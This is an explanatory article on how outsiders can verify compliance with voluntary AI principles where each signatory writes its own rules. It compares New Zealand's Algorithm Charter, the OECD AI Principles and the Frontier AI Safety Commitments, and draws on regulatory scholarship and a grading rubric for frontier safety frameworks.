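# Verifying compliance with shared AI principles when each signatory writes its own rules

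## Three sets of AI principles that leave the details to those who sign

Over the past decade, governments and companies have published many statements of principle about artificial intelligence (AI). In a common kind, a group of governments, public agencies or companies agrees on a short text of shared principles. Each signatory, meaning a member that has publicly signed up, then decides for itself what the principles require of it in practice, often in a policy of its own called an implementing document.

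Three sets of AI principles leave the details to those who sign, and each covers a different kind of signatory. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter covers agencies within one government. The AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, cover national governments. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in 2024, cover companies that build the most capable AI models. All three are voluntary, but they differ considerably in how much the shared text specifies and in who is told what the signatories do.

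### New Zealand's Algorithm Charter

In 2018 two senior New Zealand officials reviewed how 14 government agencies used algorithms and found a range of safeguards and little consistency between agencies. *An Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), a briefing from Stats NZ, the national statistics office, to its minister, gave that inconsistency as the problem a charter would address. A public consultation on a draft charter drew 34 written submissions, and the Minister of Statistics, James Shaw, launched the final version in July 2020.

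The official page, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, lists six commitments:

1. Transparency: explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions.
2. Partnership: embed a te ao Māori perspective (a Māori view of the world) in developing and using algorithms, consistent with the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs.
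3. People: engage with those who have an interest in an algorithm, and consult those whom its use affects.
4. Data: understand the limits of the data, and identify and manage bias.
5. Privacy, ethics and human rights: have peers regularly review algorithms for unintended consequences, and act on what they find.
6. Human oversight: name a contact point for public inquiries, provide a way to challenge or appeal decisions, and explain what part humans play in them.

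Some of these are easy to check from outside, such as whether an agency has named a contact point. Under transparency, by contrast, plain-English documentation and information about the data are things that an explanation "may include". This discretionary language leaves the signatory free to provide them or not.

Twenty-one agencies signed the charter at launch. Shaw's launch statement, Green Party of Aotearoa New Zealand's *New Algorithm Charter a world-first*, lists the tax department, the Ministry of Justice, the Defence Force and the children's ministry, Oranga Tamariki, among them. By September 2020 there were 26 signatories, according to Open Government Partnership New Zealand's *Commitment 8 progress report September 2020* (2020). The consultancy Taylor Fry counted 27, more than half of all government departments, in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year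 1 Review* (2021). The official page now lists 29, including the police, who were not on the first list.

The Charter does not define "algorithm". The official explanation is that risk has little to do with the type of algorithm, since a very simple one can do as much harm as a complex one. The consultation draft covered only "operational" algorithms, meaning those that significantly affect decisions about people, but many submitters wanted it to cover every algorithm. In February 2020 Stats NZ moved towards that position, proposing to cover all new algorithms immediately and existing ones after five years. Two weeks later, according to data.govt.nz's *Developing the Charter* (2020), officials told the minister that some agencies, including heavy users of data, would refuse to sign on those terms. At that stage officials still planned to use a common definition from the 2018 review, under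 which an algorithm is an analytical process that evaluates information to find patterns and so inform decisions.

By July a risk matrix had replaced the common definition. Stats NZ's *Releasing the Algorithm Charter* (2020), the briefing that accompanied the final text, presents the matrix as the answer to the disagreement over scope. An agency rates each algorithm, or group of algorithms, by the likelihood and severity of harm. It must apply the Charter if the rating is high, "should" if it is moderate, and "could" if it is low. The firm obligation therefore covers only algorithms that the agency itself rates as high-risk.

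Several submitters had asked for an independent body to monitor compliance with the Charter. Stats NZ decided against one. It argued that in New Zealand's devolved public service, each chief executive already answers to the State Services Commissioner for the agency's decisions, and the public can already complain to the Ombudsman or, on privacy, to the Privacy Commissioner. The Charter gave these existing offices no special mandate to oversee it. The February briefing also suggested a quarterly public list of new algorithms, which the Government Chief Data Steward would compile from information that signatories supplied. The final Charter includes no such list and doesn't require signatories to report to any central body.

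### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's ministerial council adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019. The first signatories, which the OECD calls adherents, were its 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Digital Watch counted 47 adherents, including the European Union, when the OECD revised the text in May 2024 (*OECD updates its AI Principles*). Saudi Arabia joined in 2025 (Saudi Gazette, *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation*, 2025).

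The principles make up the first half of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). There are five:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for law, for human rights and for the values of democracy, among them fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Adherents undertake to promote and implement the principles. The OECD also calls on all "AI actors" to do so, meaning any organisation or person with an active role in building or running an AI system. These include companies that have not signed. The second half consists of five recommendations for governments alone. They should invest in AI research, foster an inclusive "ecosystem" of data and computing infrastructure, shape a policy environment that works across borders, prepare workers for change, and co-operate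 internationally.

Unlike the New Zealand drafters, the OECD defines an AI system, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It updated this definition in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. The May 2024 revision was more substantive, adding passages on misinformation and on ways to override, repair or retire a system that behaves in undesired ways.

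Governments therefore share an understanding of what the principles are about, but what they require in a given case is much less settled. AI actors should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", and should explain the logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". Governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research. Suppose one government passes a law that gives every refused loan applicant a right to an explanation, and another publishes voluntary guidance for banks. Both can fairly report that they have acted on the transparency principle.

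The OECD's AI principles are set out in a Recommendation, which is "not legally binding", unlike OECD Decisions, which bind members. A Recommendation represents a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best" to implement it, so a government that tried and failed could claim to have met it. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee reports to the council on implementation, at first after five years and then at least every ten. Its 2024 report concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. No provision sets a consequence for an adherent that does not.

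### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, the hosts announced that 16 companies had agreed to a common set of safety commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names them. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

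*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, has three outcomes and eight numbered paragraphs. Under the first, companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. Under the second, they are accountable for developing and deploying those models safely, which includes assigning roles and resources inside the company. Under the third, their approach is "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments.

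The companies promised to show how they had done this by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A company implements the principles through this frontier safety framework, which sets out which dangers it tests for, the thresholds (levels of capability or risk) at which it says it will act, and what it will then do.

Under paragraph II, the central provision, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. The company must explain how it chose each threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The common text includes no figures and does not list the dangers that count as severe. Companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home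 governments "as appropriate".

The best-known pledge in the text depends on that paragraph. A company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep risks below its thresholds. The company sets those thresholds itself and, under paragraph IV, also assesses whether the remaining risk falls below them. The pledge is therefore only as specific as the company's framework, and a company with a vague or very high threshold gives up little by making it.

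The provisions on openness are similar. Companies promise to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should share anything they withhold with trusted actors. They also promise to explain "how, if at all," they involve outsiders in checking their work, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so.

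The companies' text leaves risk thresholds open. At the same summit, twenty-seven countries agreed to develop shared ones, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). They aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

The table sets out how each instrument divides the work between the common text and the signatory.

| | Algorithm Charter | OECD AI Principles | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
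|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in common | Six commitments and a risk matrix | Five principles, five recommendations to governments, a definition of "AI system" | Three outcomes, a duty to publish a framework, a pledge to stop if risks stay above the thresholds |
| Signatory decides | What counts as an algorithm, how risky each one is, how to meet each commitment | Which laws and policies to adopt, what is "appropriate to the context" | Which severe risks to cover, where the thresholds lie, whether a model has crossed one |
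| Who is told | The public, by each agency separately | The OECD Council, in periodic reports by a committee | The public, through the framework; trusted actors for sensitive detail |
| On a breach | No penalty; complaints to the agency, the Ombudsman or the Privacy Commissioner | No penalty | No penalty |

### Why the drafters left the details open

Signatories work in different circumstances, and the New Zealand drafters emphasized this most. Some agencies already had well-developed rules for their algorithms and others had none. Stats NZ argued that a voluntary charter would give clear expectations to agencies that wanted them without being "overly prescriptive" to the rest. Agencies also knew their own work best, so they could best judge the risk of harm. Taylor Fry's reviewers later found that some agencies had long used sophisticated algorithms to make decisions about individuals, while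 others barely used algorithms at all.

Stats NZ expected civil-society groups to object that agencies would be judging their own work. It answered that, in its experience of working with them, the agencies "have the best interests of the public in mind", and that a review after one year would check how self-assessment was going. The first part of that answer is an expression of trust from an office that itself signed the Charter. A small number of agencies wanted less latitude and asked for detailed definitions of each risk category so that they could apply the matrix. Stats NZ replied that the Charter was "not designed to be a technical document".

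Differences between agencies are a good reason for them to take different measures, but a weaker reason to let each agency decide whether the rules apply to it. Canada's federal government separates these two questions in its Directive on Automated Decision Making. According to johnielb's *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, the directive specifies which levels of impact require peer review and who is qualified to carry it out, and requires more expertise as the impact rises.

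The Seoul commitments leave the details to companies mainly because the science is still evolving. For the same reason, the text allows companies to change their approach, provided they say so publicly and give reasons. Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science", and the OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time". This is a sound argument for letting thresholds change, but it does not by itself show that each company should have its own, since the science is equally immature for all of them. The case for separate thresholds also depends on the claims that nobody yet knows where the right ones lie and that trying several will teach more than trying one. Some supporters of the commitments seem to have hoped for this kind of learning. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments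 to speed up the creation of shared standards. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher on long-term AI risks, was more impatient and said that thresholds "need to be interoperable".

Another reason to leave the details to signatories is to attract more signatures. New Zealand provides unusually direct evidence of this because it released its officials' advice. In a February 2020 memo to the minister, officials weighed each option for the Charter's scope against the number of agencies likely to sign. They advised that covering all algorithms would do the most for public trust but place the greatest burden on agencies. Limiting the Charter to operational algorithms would cover one to six per agency and make it more likely that many agencies would sign. Agencies also warned that a broad charter would stifle innovation. The law firm Buddle Findlay traces the voluntary design to an earlier charter on accessible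 public information, where officials faced the same choice and made the scheme voluntary to avoid watering down its requirements.

It is less clear whether this flexibility persuaded the agencies that mattered to sign. Taylor Fry wrote that the 27 signatories included the most significant users of data. Buddle Findlay takes the same review to indicate that several data-heavy agencies that had raised concerns did not sign. Both may be right, but that would mean flexibility did not persuade everyone it was meant to. The heads of New Zealand's two intelligence agencies had told Stats NZ that their own inspector-general already provided enough oversight.

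Rishi Sunak, then prime minister of Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, called it a world first to have so many leading companies from so many parts of the globe agree to the same commitments. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) points out that Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, signed the text that lets each company set its own thresholds, while China did not join the governments' statement on shared ones. This suggests that open terms helped attract signatories, though a company and a state are not directly comparable, and China may have had other reasons for staying away. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' pledge to halt dangerous models, but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

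## What "compliance" means when the signatory writes the rule

A signatory that claims to comply with a set of shared principles may mean that it has written a document to implement them, that the document implements them fairly, that it follows the document, or that following the document achieves the principles' purpose. A signatory can meet one of these standards and fail another, and an outsider needs different evidence to check each.

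| Name | Question | Evidence | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Has the signatory produced an implementing document? | The document itself | Anyone, once the signatory publishes it |
| Fidelity | Does the document answer to the shared principles? | The document and the common text, side by side | Anyone who can read both |
| Adherence | Does the signatory follow its document? | Test records, release decisions, staff accounts | Mostly the signatory |
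| Adequacy | Does what the signatory does achieve the purpose of the principles? | The harm that occurred, and the harm that would have occurred otherwise | Nobody in full |

Existence is the easiest to settle and the least informative, since a page of good intentions counts as a document.

Assessing fidelity takes judgement, because shared principles are often too vague for any document to contradict. One remedy is to break a principle into smaller questions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks eight commitments that AI companies made to the US government in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the wording of the commitments. A pledge about risks to society, for instance, becomes four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps to advance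 privacy, and takes steps to protect children. This makes the paper's reading of the pledge explicit, so others can dispute it, but two assessors could still disagree about whether a company "empowers" a team.

Signatories hold most of the evidence on whether they comply. Wang and colleagues relied on what companies had published about themselves, scoring a one where they found documents showing that the company had done what it promised and a zero where they found none. A company could therefore score zero because it broke a promise or because it kept the promise in private, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compares the frameworks of twelve companies with 65 criteria drawn from risk-management standards, has the same limit, because published documents alone cannot show whether companies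 put their commitments into practice. Outsiders have done little other checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to the newness of most frameworks, the scarcity of public information and the lack of standardised external audits.

Even the signatory has difficulty judging whether its own rules are adequate. A welfare agency can at least measure whether its algorithm wrongly refuses one group of applicants more often than another. But a frontier safety framework is meant to prevent rare disasters, so a year without one doesn't show whether its safeguards work.

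### A strict rule broken once and a loose rule never broken

Suppose two companies, A and B, sign a pledge to test their AI models properly for dangerous abilities before release. Company A's framework requires independent specialists to test every model for 30 days before release. Company B's framework commits it to "such testing as it considers appropriate". Over two years, each company releases five models. Company A allows the full 30 days for four of them but cuts the fifth test to 20 days because a rival is about to launch. Company B tests each of its models for two days.

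The companies tie on existence. Company A is well ahead on fidelity, because its framework defines "properly" by specifying who tests, for how long, and what happens in the meantime, while company B's framework leaves the definition to company B. Company B is ahead on adherence, having kept its rule five times out of five to company A's four, but it could have done so while spending little or no time testing each model.

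Adequacy depends on facts that neither framework contains. If one of each company's five models has a dangerous ability, each model is equally likely to be the one, and testers need 25 days to find it, company A has a four in five chance of catching it and company B has none. If none of the models is dangerous, both companies end the two years with clean records. If company A's specialists are looking for the wrong danger, their 30 days may achieve no more than company B's two.

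If company B instead tested every model for 40 days, although its framework did not require it, it would lead on adherence and probably on adequacy, and trail only on fidelity. Its lower fidelity would still matter, because company B could stop testing at any time without breaking a rule.

An outsider who asks only which company kept its promises will rank company B first in both versions. If customers and journalists reward companies for ranking higher, the easiest way for company A to move up is to promise less.

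### The sceptic's argument

Cases like company B's invite a general argument against pledges of this kind:

1. A party that sets its own test can set one that it will pass.
2. So the fact that it passes carries no information.
3. So nobody can verify the pledge.

Under all three AI instruments the first premise is largely true, since no outside body has to approve an implementing document before it takes effect. But the premise is weaker than it looks because the signatory chooses its test in public. Anyone can compare company B's sentence with the pledge and see how little the sentence adds. Choosing an easy test is itself evidence about the signatory's fidelity, and no insider has to supply it. A company also writes thresholds for models it has not yet built, so it cannot be sure which tests it will pass. It can rewrite a test it is about to fail, but under the Seoul commitments it must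 do so openly, and readers who kept the old version can compare the two.

Most of the disagreement is over the inference from the first premise to the second. A pass is informative only if a careful company is more likely to pass than a careless one. If outsiders saw only the results, and each company had picked a test it was certain to pass, careful and careless companies would look the same and the sceptic would be right. But outsiders usually see the test as well as the result, and a strict test is expensive because Company A has to pay specialists and delay its products.

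Whether that expense separates careful companies from careless ones depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a strict framework is worth $10 million to a company in reputation. A careful company, which would do most of the testing anyway, can keep to it for an extra $6 million. A careless company would have to spend $15 million, so it would lose money by keeping to the framework, but it might adopt the framework and then break it. If exposure would cost it $100 million, this bluff is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. So outsiders can learn something about a company from its strict rule only where a breach has a fair chance of coming to light, and where customers, investors or governments care enough about strictness to reward it.

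*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) warns that some firms adopt voluntary environmental schemes purely for publicity, and that where nobody enforces the plans, those firms will be tempted "to have their cake and pollute too".

Verification involves several separate checks, which the sceptic's conclusion overlooks. Even if passing carried no information, anyone could still check whether a signatory has a written rule and whether it follows that rule. A written rule also makes it possible to identify a breach. Company A's 20-day test is a breach only because company A committed in writing to 30 days. An employee of company B who saw a test end early might be alarmed, but would have no broken promise to report.

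The criminologist Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, took this point further, using company accounts as his example. Most countries could prosecute firms whose accounts were not "true and fair", but the phrase was so loose that defendants could easily find an eminent accountant to approve whatever they had done. Detailed rules for everyone would have solved that problem, but no single set could suit both a backyard business and a multinational. Braithwaite proposed that each company write its own accounting rules, which a government agency would ratify and investors could read. Any departure from them would then by definition be unacceptable, and punishable. On this view, a rule the signatory writes can be easier to enforce than a common one, because it can be specific without having to fit anybody else.

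### Rules that companies write and governments enforce

Braithwaite's proposal had safeguards that the AI charters lack. Government would compel every company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency would give citizens' groups a chance to comment, then approve the rules or send them back as too weak. The company would then set up its own independent inspectors. If managers overruled the inspectors, the company's director of compliance would have to tell the agency, and failing to do so would be a crime. Government inspectors would mainly audit the company's inspectors but also make some checks of their own.

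Braithwaite favored relying on insiders partly because they see more. At one Australian drug factory he visited, the parent company's inspectors came twice a year without warning, usually three of them, and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. But he thought that firms' greater ability to regulate themselves did not make them more willing to do so, and he called this the fundamental weakness of voluntary schemes. He and the legal scholar Ian Ayres later included a revised and expanded version of the 1982 article in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

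Braithwaite considered the objection that companies would write their rules to evade the spirit of the law. He conceded that there was no satisfactory answer, except that businesses find ways around every system of control. He suspected that simple rules written by a company would be no easier to evade than complex rules written by a government, because complexity so often prevents convictions, but he said only evidence could settle the matter. His reply also relies on the approval step, which would have sent company B's rule back for revision. None of the three AI instruments has such a step, so his optimism does not apply to them. It is also unclear whether detailed government rules would work better for AI. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, leaves open whether companies' weak incentives make broad principles riskier, because firms can't be trusted with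 the discretion, or detailed rules riskier, because firms will tick boxes and game them.

Coglianese and Lazer studied a wider family of laws, which they named management-based regulation. These laws require firms to analyse their own risks and write their own plans for controlling them, whereas other laws prescribe the equipment or methods firms must use or the results they must achieve. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where firms differ greatly or their technology changes quickly, and where the regulator cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions.

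They also modelled how a firm behaves under such a law. The firm first decides whether to plan at all. Planning costs it an amount C, and only by planning does it learn M, its net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. Left alone, a firm plans if the gain it expects is larger than C, and it carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. This produces four cases:

- If planning and carrying out the plan both pay, a voluntary scheme is enough.
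- If planning looks too expensive but the finished plan would pay, government need only make firms plan. Massachusetts does this for toxic chemicals: firms must write plans for using less of them but need not follow the plans. In one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.
- If planning pays but the plan turns out to be a burden, government has to enforce the plan.
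- If neither pays, which the authors think is probably the most common case, government has to enforce both.

In the third case, a firm can have a reason not to plan. A firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million has an expected gain of $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal something useful only to the public, which the regulator would then force the firm to do at a cost of $2 million. That adds an expected cost of $200,000, so the firm expects to lose $100,000 and prefers not to plan. A firm that has already planned has a reason to hide what it found. For this reason, Coglianese and Lazer argue that government cannot just hold firms to whatever plans they write, and must at least make the planning transparent. Signatories to AI principles have a similar incentive to write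 vague rules whenever outsiders punish breaches and ignore vagueness. Company A, criticised for its 20-day test, can avoid another scandal by copying company B's rule.

American food safety regulation shows how hard it is, even with the force of law, to tell whether a company's plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. From the 1990s federal agencies required food processors to identify the points in production at which they could control contamination, set a limit for each, and keep records. Three years after the rule took effect for fish, most processors still had plans that fell short of it. Fish inspectors visited about once a year, and on about half of those visits the product line they had chosen was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Meat and poultry plants had federal inspectors on site all the time, who could judge whether a plant was following its plan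 but generally lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Outsiders assessing AI companies are mostly worse placed, since they can see neither the companies' operations nor their records.

### Why a faithful signatory can still fail

For a long time, most scholars of organisations used the word "decoupling" for a gap between policy and practice, as when a company adopts a policy to cut carbon emissions and carries on as before. This is a failure of adherence. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell argued that this usage leaves out a more common and more consequential gap, between means and ends. In that case the organisation carries out its policy but the policy does not achieve its goal, which is a failure of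 adequacy. They expected this second gap to become more important as demands for accountability push organisations to bring practice into line with policy.

*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nestlé, which made substantial efforts to monitor and remedy child labour among its cocoa suppliers. Many years later, the system had still not substantially reduced child labour on the farms. An auditor who checked only whether Nestlé was running the system would have given it a good report.

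More monitoring can bring practice into line with policy, but it does much less to bring results into line with goals, and it may make results worse. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus ends in opaque institutional fields*, studied sustainability standards in fields where it is hard to see which practices work. He argued that pressing firms to comply more strictly can widen the gap between means and ends, because a uniform practice may not suit local conditions. According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that monitor activities with an unclear link to their goals also develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves constantly, and divert resources from their core goals.

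Athanasopoulou and colleagues found some support for Wijen's argument when they compared four multinational companies responding to similar outside pressures. The two with more effective social and environmental programmes learned what was happening at each site and adapted to it, while the other two focused on making practices consistent across the company. The sample is small, and the researchers judged success largely by what managers and the intended beneficiaries thought of the programmes. Still, the findings suggest that a company may look erratic to outsiders because it is adapting, since experimentation is harder for them to evaluate than consistency. An AI company that drops a test from its framework, for example, may be evading the test, or may have learned that its models are now too capable for the test to be informative.

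A breach alone does not show whether the signatory intended it. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes arose without a plan. Company A's 20-day test could be an executive's deliberate choice, which calls for a penalty, or the work of a team that misread the rule and needs better training.

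### An early rubric for AI companies

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was an early attempt to apply distinctions of this kind to AI companies. A rubric is a fixed list of criteria that an outside assessor uses to score every signatory. This one has three categories, seven criteria and 21 indicators, which are specific questions that help a grader apply the criteria. When the paper was written, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a start-up called Magic had published frameworks that met its definition.

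| Category | Criterion | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Clear causal pathways from the measures to lower risk; empirical evidence; expert agreement |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins; overlapping safeguards; stress tests; regular revision |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments; the company's competence; its resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | Clear responsibility; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
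| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources and autonomy for the staff who implement the framework |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; reasons for the commitments |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review of the framework; audits of its implementation |

Effectiveness is close to adequacy, but it is a forecast of whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. For adherence, graders estimate how likely the company is to follow the framework, based on whether it has clear responsibilities, enough staff and the right incentives. Assurance concerns how well third parties can judge effectiveness and adherence. The rubric has no separate category for fidelity to a particular shared text, although its three categories roughly correspond to the three outcomes in the Seoul commitments.

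The rubric is a better way to assess companies A and B than counting breaches. Company B would score very well on feasibility, since a rule to test as it thinks appropriate is easy to follow, but badly on credibility and transparency. Company A would score well on credibility if evidence supported its 30 days of tests, but it would lose marks on feasibility and compliance if the rushed test reflected a shortage of specialists or pressure from the sales team.

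Graders give each criterion a mark from A, the "gold standard", to F, "substandard". The authors advise against a single overall grade because the criteria are unlikely to matter equally. A framework with an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else "would not be praiseworthy". For readers who still want one number, the authors suggest giving each category a weight and multiplying the three results. A low score in any category then lowers the total, but the weights don't affect the ranking because they multiply every company's total by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, an assessor would have to raise its score to a power instead.

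The authors propose three ways of using the rubric. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, each grade the frameworks. In a Delphi study, the experts also read anonymised summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may then change their grades, though they may defer to the most prominent participant. In an audit, the graders see confidential material and can interview staff, if the company co-operates. The authors consider audits particularly useful for assessing credibility and all three adherence criteria, on which the published framework gives readers the least evidence.

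The paper's illustration grades five invented frameworks, so it does not show whether experts would agree on a real one. A framework earns a D partly for effort that is "not commensurate with the stakes" and an E partly for effort that is "clearly not commensurate", and two careful graders could easily differ over "clearly". The paper acknowledges that the middle grades are hard to tell apart, that many of the criteria resist objective measurement, and that few people have the expertise to apply them. The rubric also contains no model commitments, so a company with a poor grade learns what to improve but not how. The paper nevertheless argues that outsiders should do the judging and that companies should not "grade their own homework". It would give governments the final say, with input from academics and civil society.

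## New Zealand's Algorithm Charter: agencies decide what is covered and how risky it is

An outsider checking whether an agency complies with the Algorithm Charter first has to know which of its systems the Charter covers. The agency decides this itself, by judging what counts as an algorithm and how risky each one is. An agency that defines "algorithm" narrowly and rates every system that meets its definition as low-risk could comply without explaining any of its systems.

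### How the risk matrix works

The matrix in the Charter's text has two scales of three levels each. An agency rates an algorithm in three steps:

1. It judges how likely the algorithm is to cause an unintended adverse outcome during standard operations. The levels are improbable (unlikely but possible), occasional (likely to happen some time) and probable (likely to happen often).
2. It judges the impact of such an outcome. Low means isolated "and/or" not serious, moderate means that it reaches a moderate number of people and/or is moderately severe, and high means widespread and/or serious.
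3. It finds the cell where the two judgements meet, which gives an overall rating of low, moderate or high and so decides whether it "could", "should" or "must" apply the Charter.

The Ministry of Justice's *The Algorithm Charter*, a public web page, describes an algorithm that the ministry has used since 2016 to help collect fines. Each day it lists the debtors whose wages or benefits the ministry could dock for unpaid fines, and staff use the list to check cases before they issue orders. Suppose a fines office and a student-loan office each run an algorithm like this one, with the same results. In a year, each algorithm lists 20,000 debtors, 200 of them by mistake because their files are out of date. Staff catch 190 of the mistakes. The other ten debtors lose part of a week's income and get it back a month later.

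A listed debtor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of wrongly losing money, so the fines office rates the likelihood as "improbable". Ten people a year are affected, which counts as an isolated problem, and all of them get refunds, so the office rates the impact as low. Because both ratings are the lowest on their scales, the algorithm is rated low risk and the office doesn't have to do anything more.

The student-loan office finds that the algorithm gets 200 cases wrong a year, or about four every five working days, so it rates the likelihood of error as "probable". It rates the impact as high because, for somebody living on a benefit, one week with less money can mean missing the rent. It must therefore explain the algorithm, have it peer reviewed, consult the people affected and provide a way to appeal.

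Both offices' readings fit the matrix, because the Charter doesn't specify whether to measure likelihood per person or per year, or whether to count mistakes that staff catch. The impact levels also overlap. Harm that is serious for ten people and affects nobody else fits "low" because it is isolated and "high" because it is serious. A third office might not use the matrix at all. The algorithm's list follows fixed criteria, so the office could call the algorithm a business rule, and under the Charter signatories are expected to exclude most business rules.

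The Ministry of Justice interpreted the charter's scope more broadly. It publishes matrix ratings for this algorithm and for two others used in debt collection, although none of the three uses machine learning. That is more than most signatories have done, but when published ratings differ between agencies, readers cannot tell whether the cause is the algorithms' risk or the agencies' standards.

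### What the Year 1 Review found

Stats NZ hired Taylor Fry to review the Charter's first year, and the Year 1 Review is dated 20 December 2021. Two consultants held 25 interviews of about an hour each. Fifteen were with 14 agencies chosen as the most likely to have high-risk algorithms (one large ministry had two interviews). The other ten were with outside experts, including academics, Māori data specialists and Transparency International. Taylor Fry also sent online questionnaires to other signatories, to 18 agencies that had not signed and to senior managers in charge of analytics. It also read agencies' policies and some foreign frameworks.

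Stats NZ excluded from the review the Charter's text, its voluntary nature, its restriction to the public sector, and its outcomes and value for money. It judged that the Charter was too new for anyone to assess outcomes. The reviewers still touched on some of these subjects, but most of their evidence is what agencies told them about their own work, and they did not test any algorithm. The review also presents a police-commissioned stocktake of algorithms as an example of progress. According to a later Stats NZ briefing, that stocktake was carried out by Taylor Fry, the consultancy that wrote the review.

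Nearly everyone Taylor Fry spoke to supported the Charter. Most signatories had changed something at least partly because of it, for example by setting up an ethics committee or asking suppliers harder questions about their models. Their most substantial response was to list their algorithms and rate the risks. Few had applied the commitments to particular algorithms, and most had yet to tackle harder tasks such as finding and managing bias. The reviewers could not always tell whether the Charter had caused a change, because several other data ethics frameworks had appeared at about the same time. They were more confident that most of the algorithm lists some agencies had put online would not exist without the Charter.

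Agencies had mostly worked on the charter alone, without knowing what others were doing. Several worried that another agency had found a better way. Each also separately approached the same small group of Māori data experts, often asking for unpaid advice.

Agencies had spent a good deal of effort working out what counts as an algorithm. Some had hundreds of processes to assess. They were unsure about tools that save time without informing a decision, about models that guide funding or policy but never affect an individual case, and about whether a set of business rules was one algorithm, several or none. According to *Guidance must acknowledge different requirements across different use cases*, the government's 2018 stocktake had sorted algorithms into three kinds: operational algorithms that make or recommend decisions about individuals, algorithms for policy and research, and business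 rules. Taylor Fry nevertheless advised against adding a definition to the Charter, because it might accidentally exclude some algorithms, and suggested more guidance and examples instead. Stats NZ had already supplied some worked examples, as promised in its *Finalising the work*, and many agencies had found them useful.

Most agencies thought the matrix too simple for their needs, and the heaviest users of algorithms were the least likely to find it useful. Some had replaced it with their own tools, so two agencies' ratings might come from different tests. Others thought it understated risk because it measures direct effects on people and ignores indirect ones, such as a model's influence on social policy. One expert pointed out that the Department of Conservation might use algorithms that affect the natural environment.

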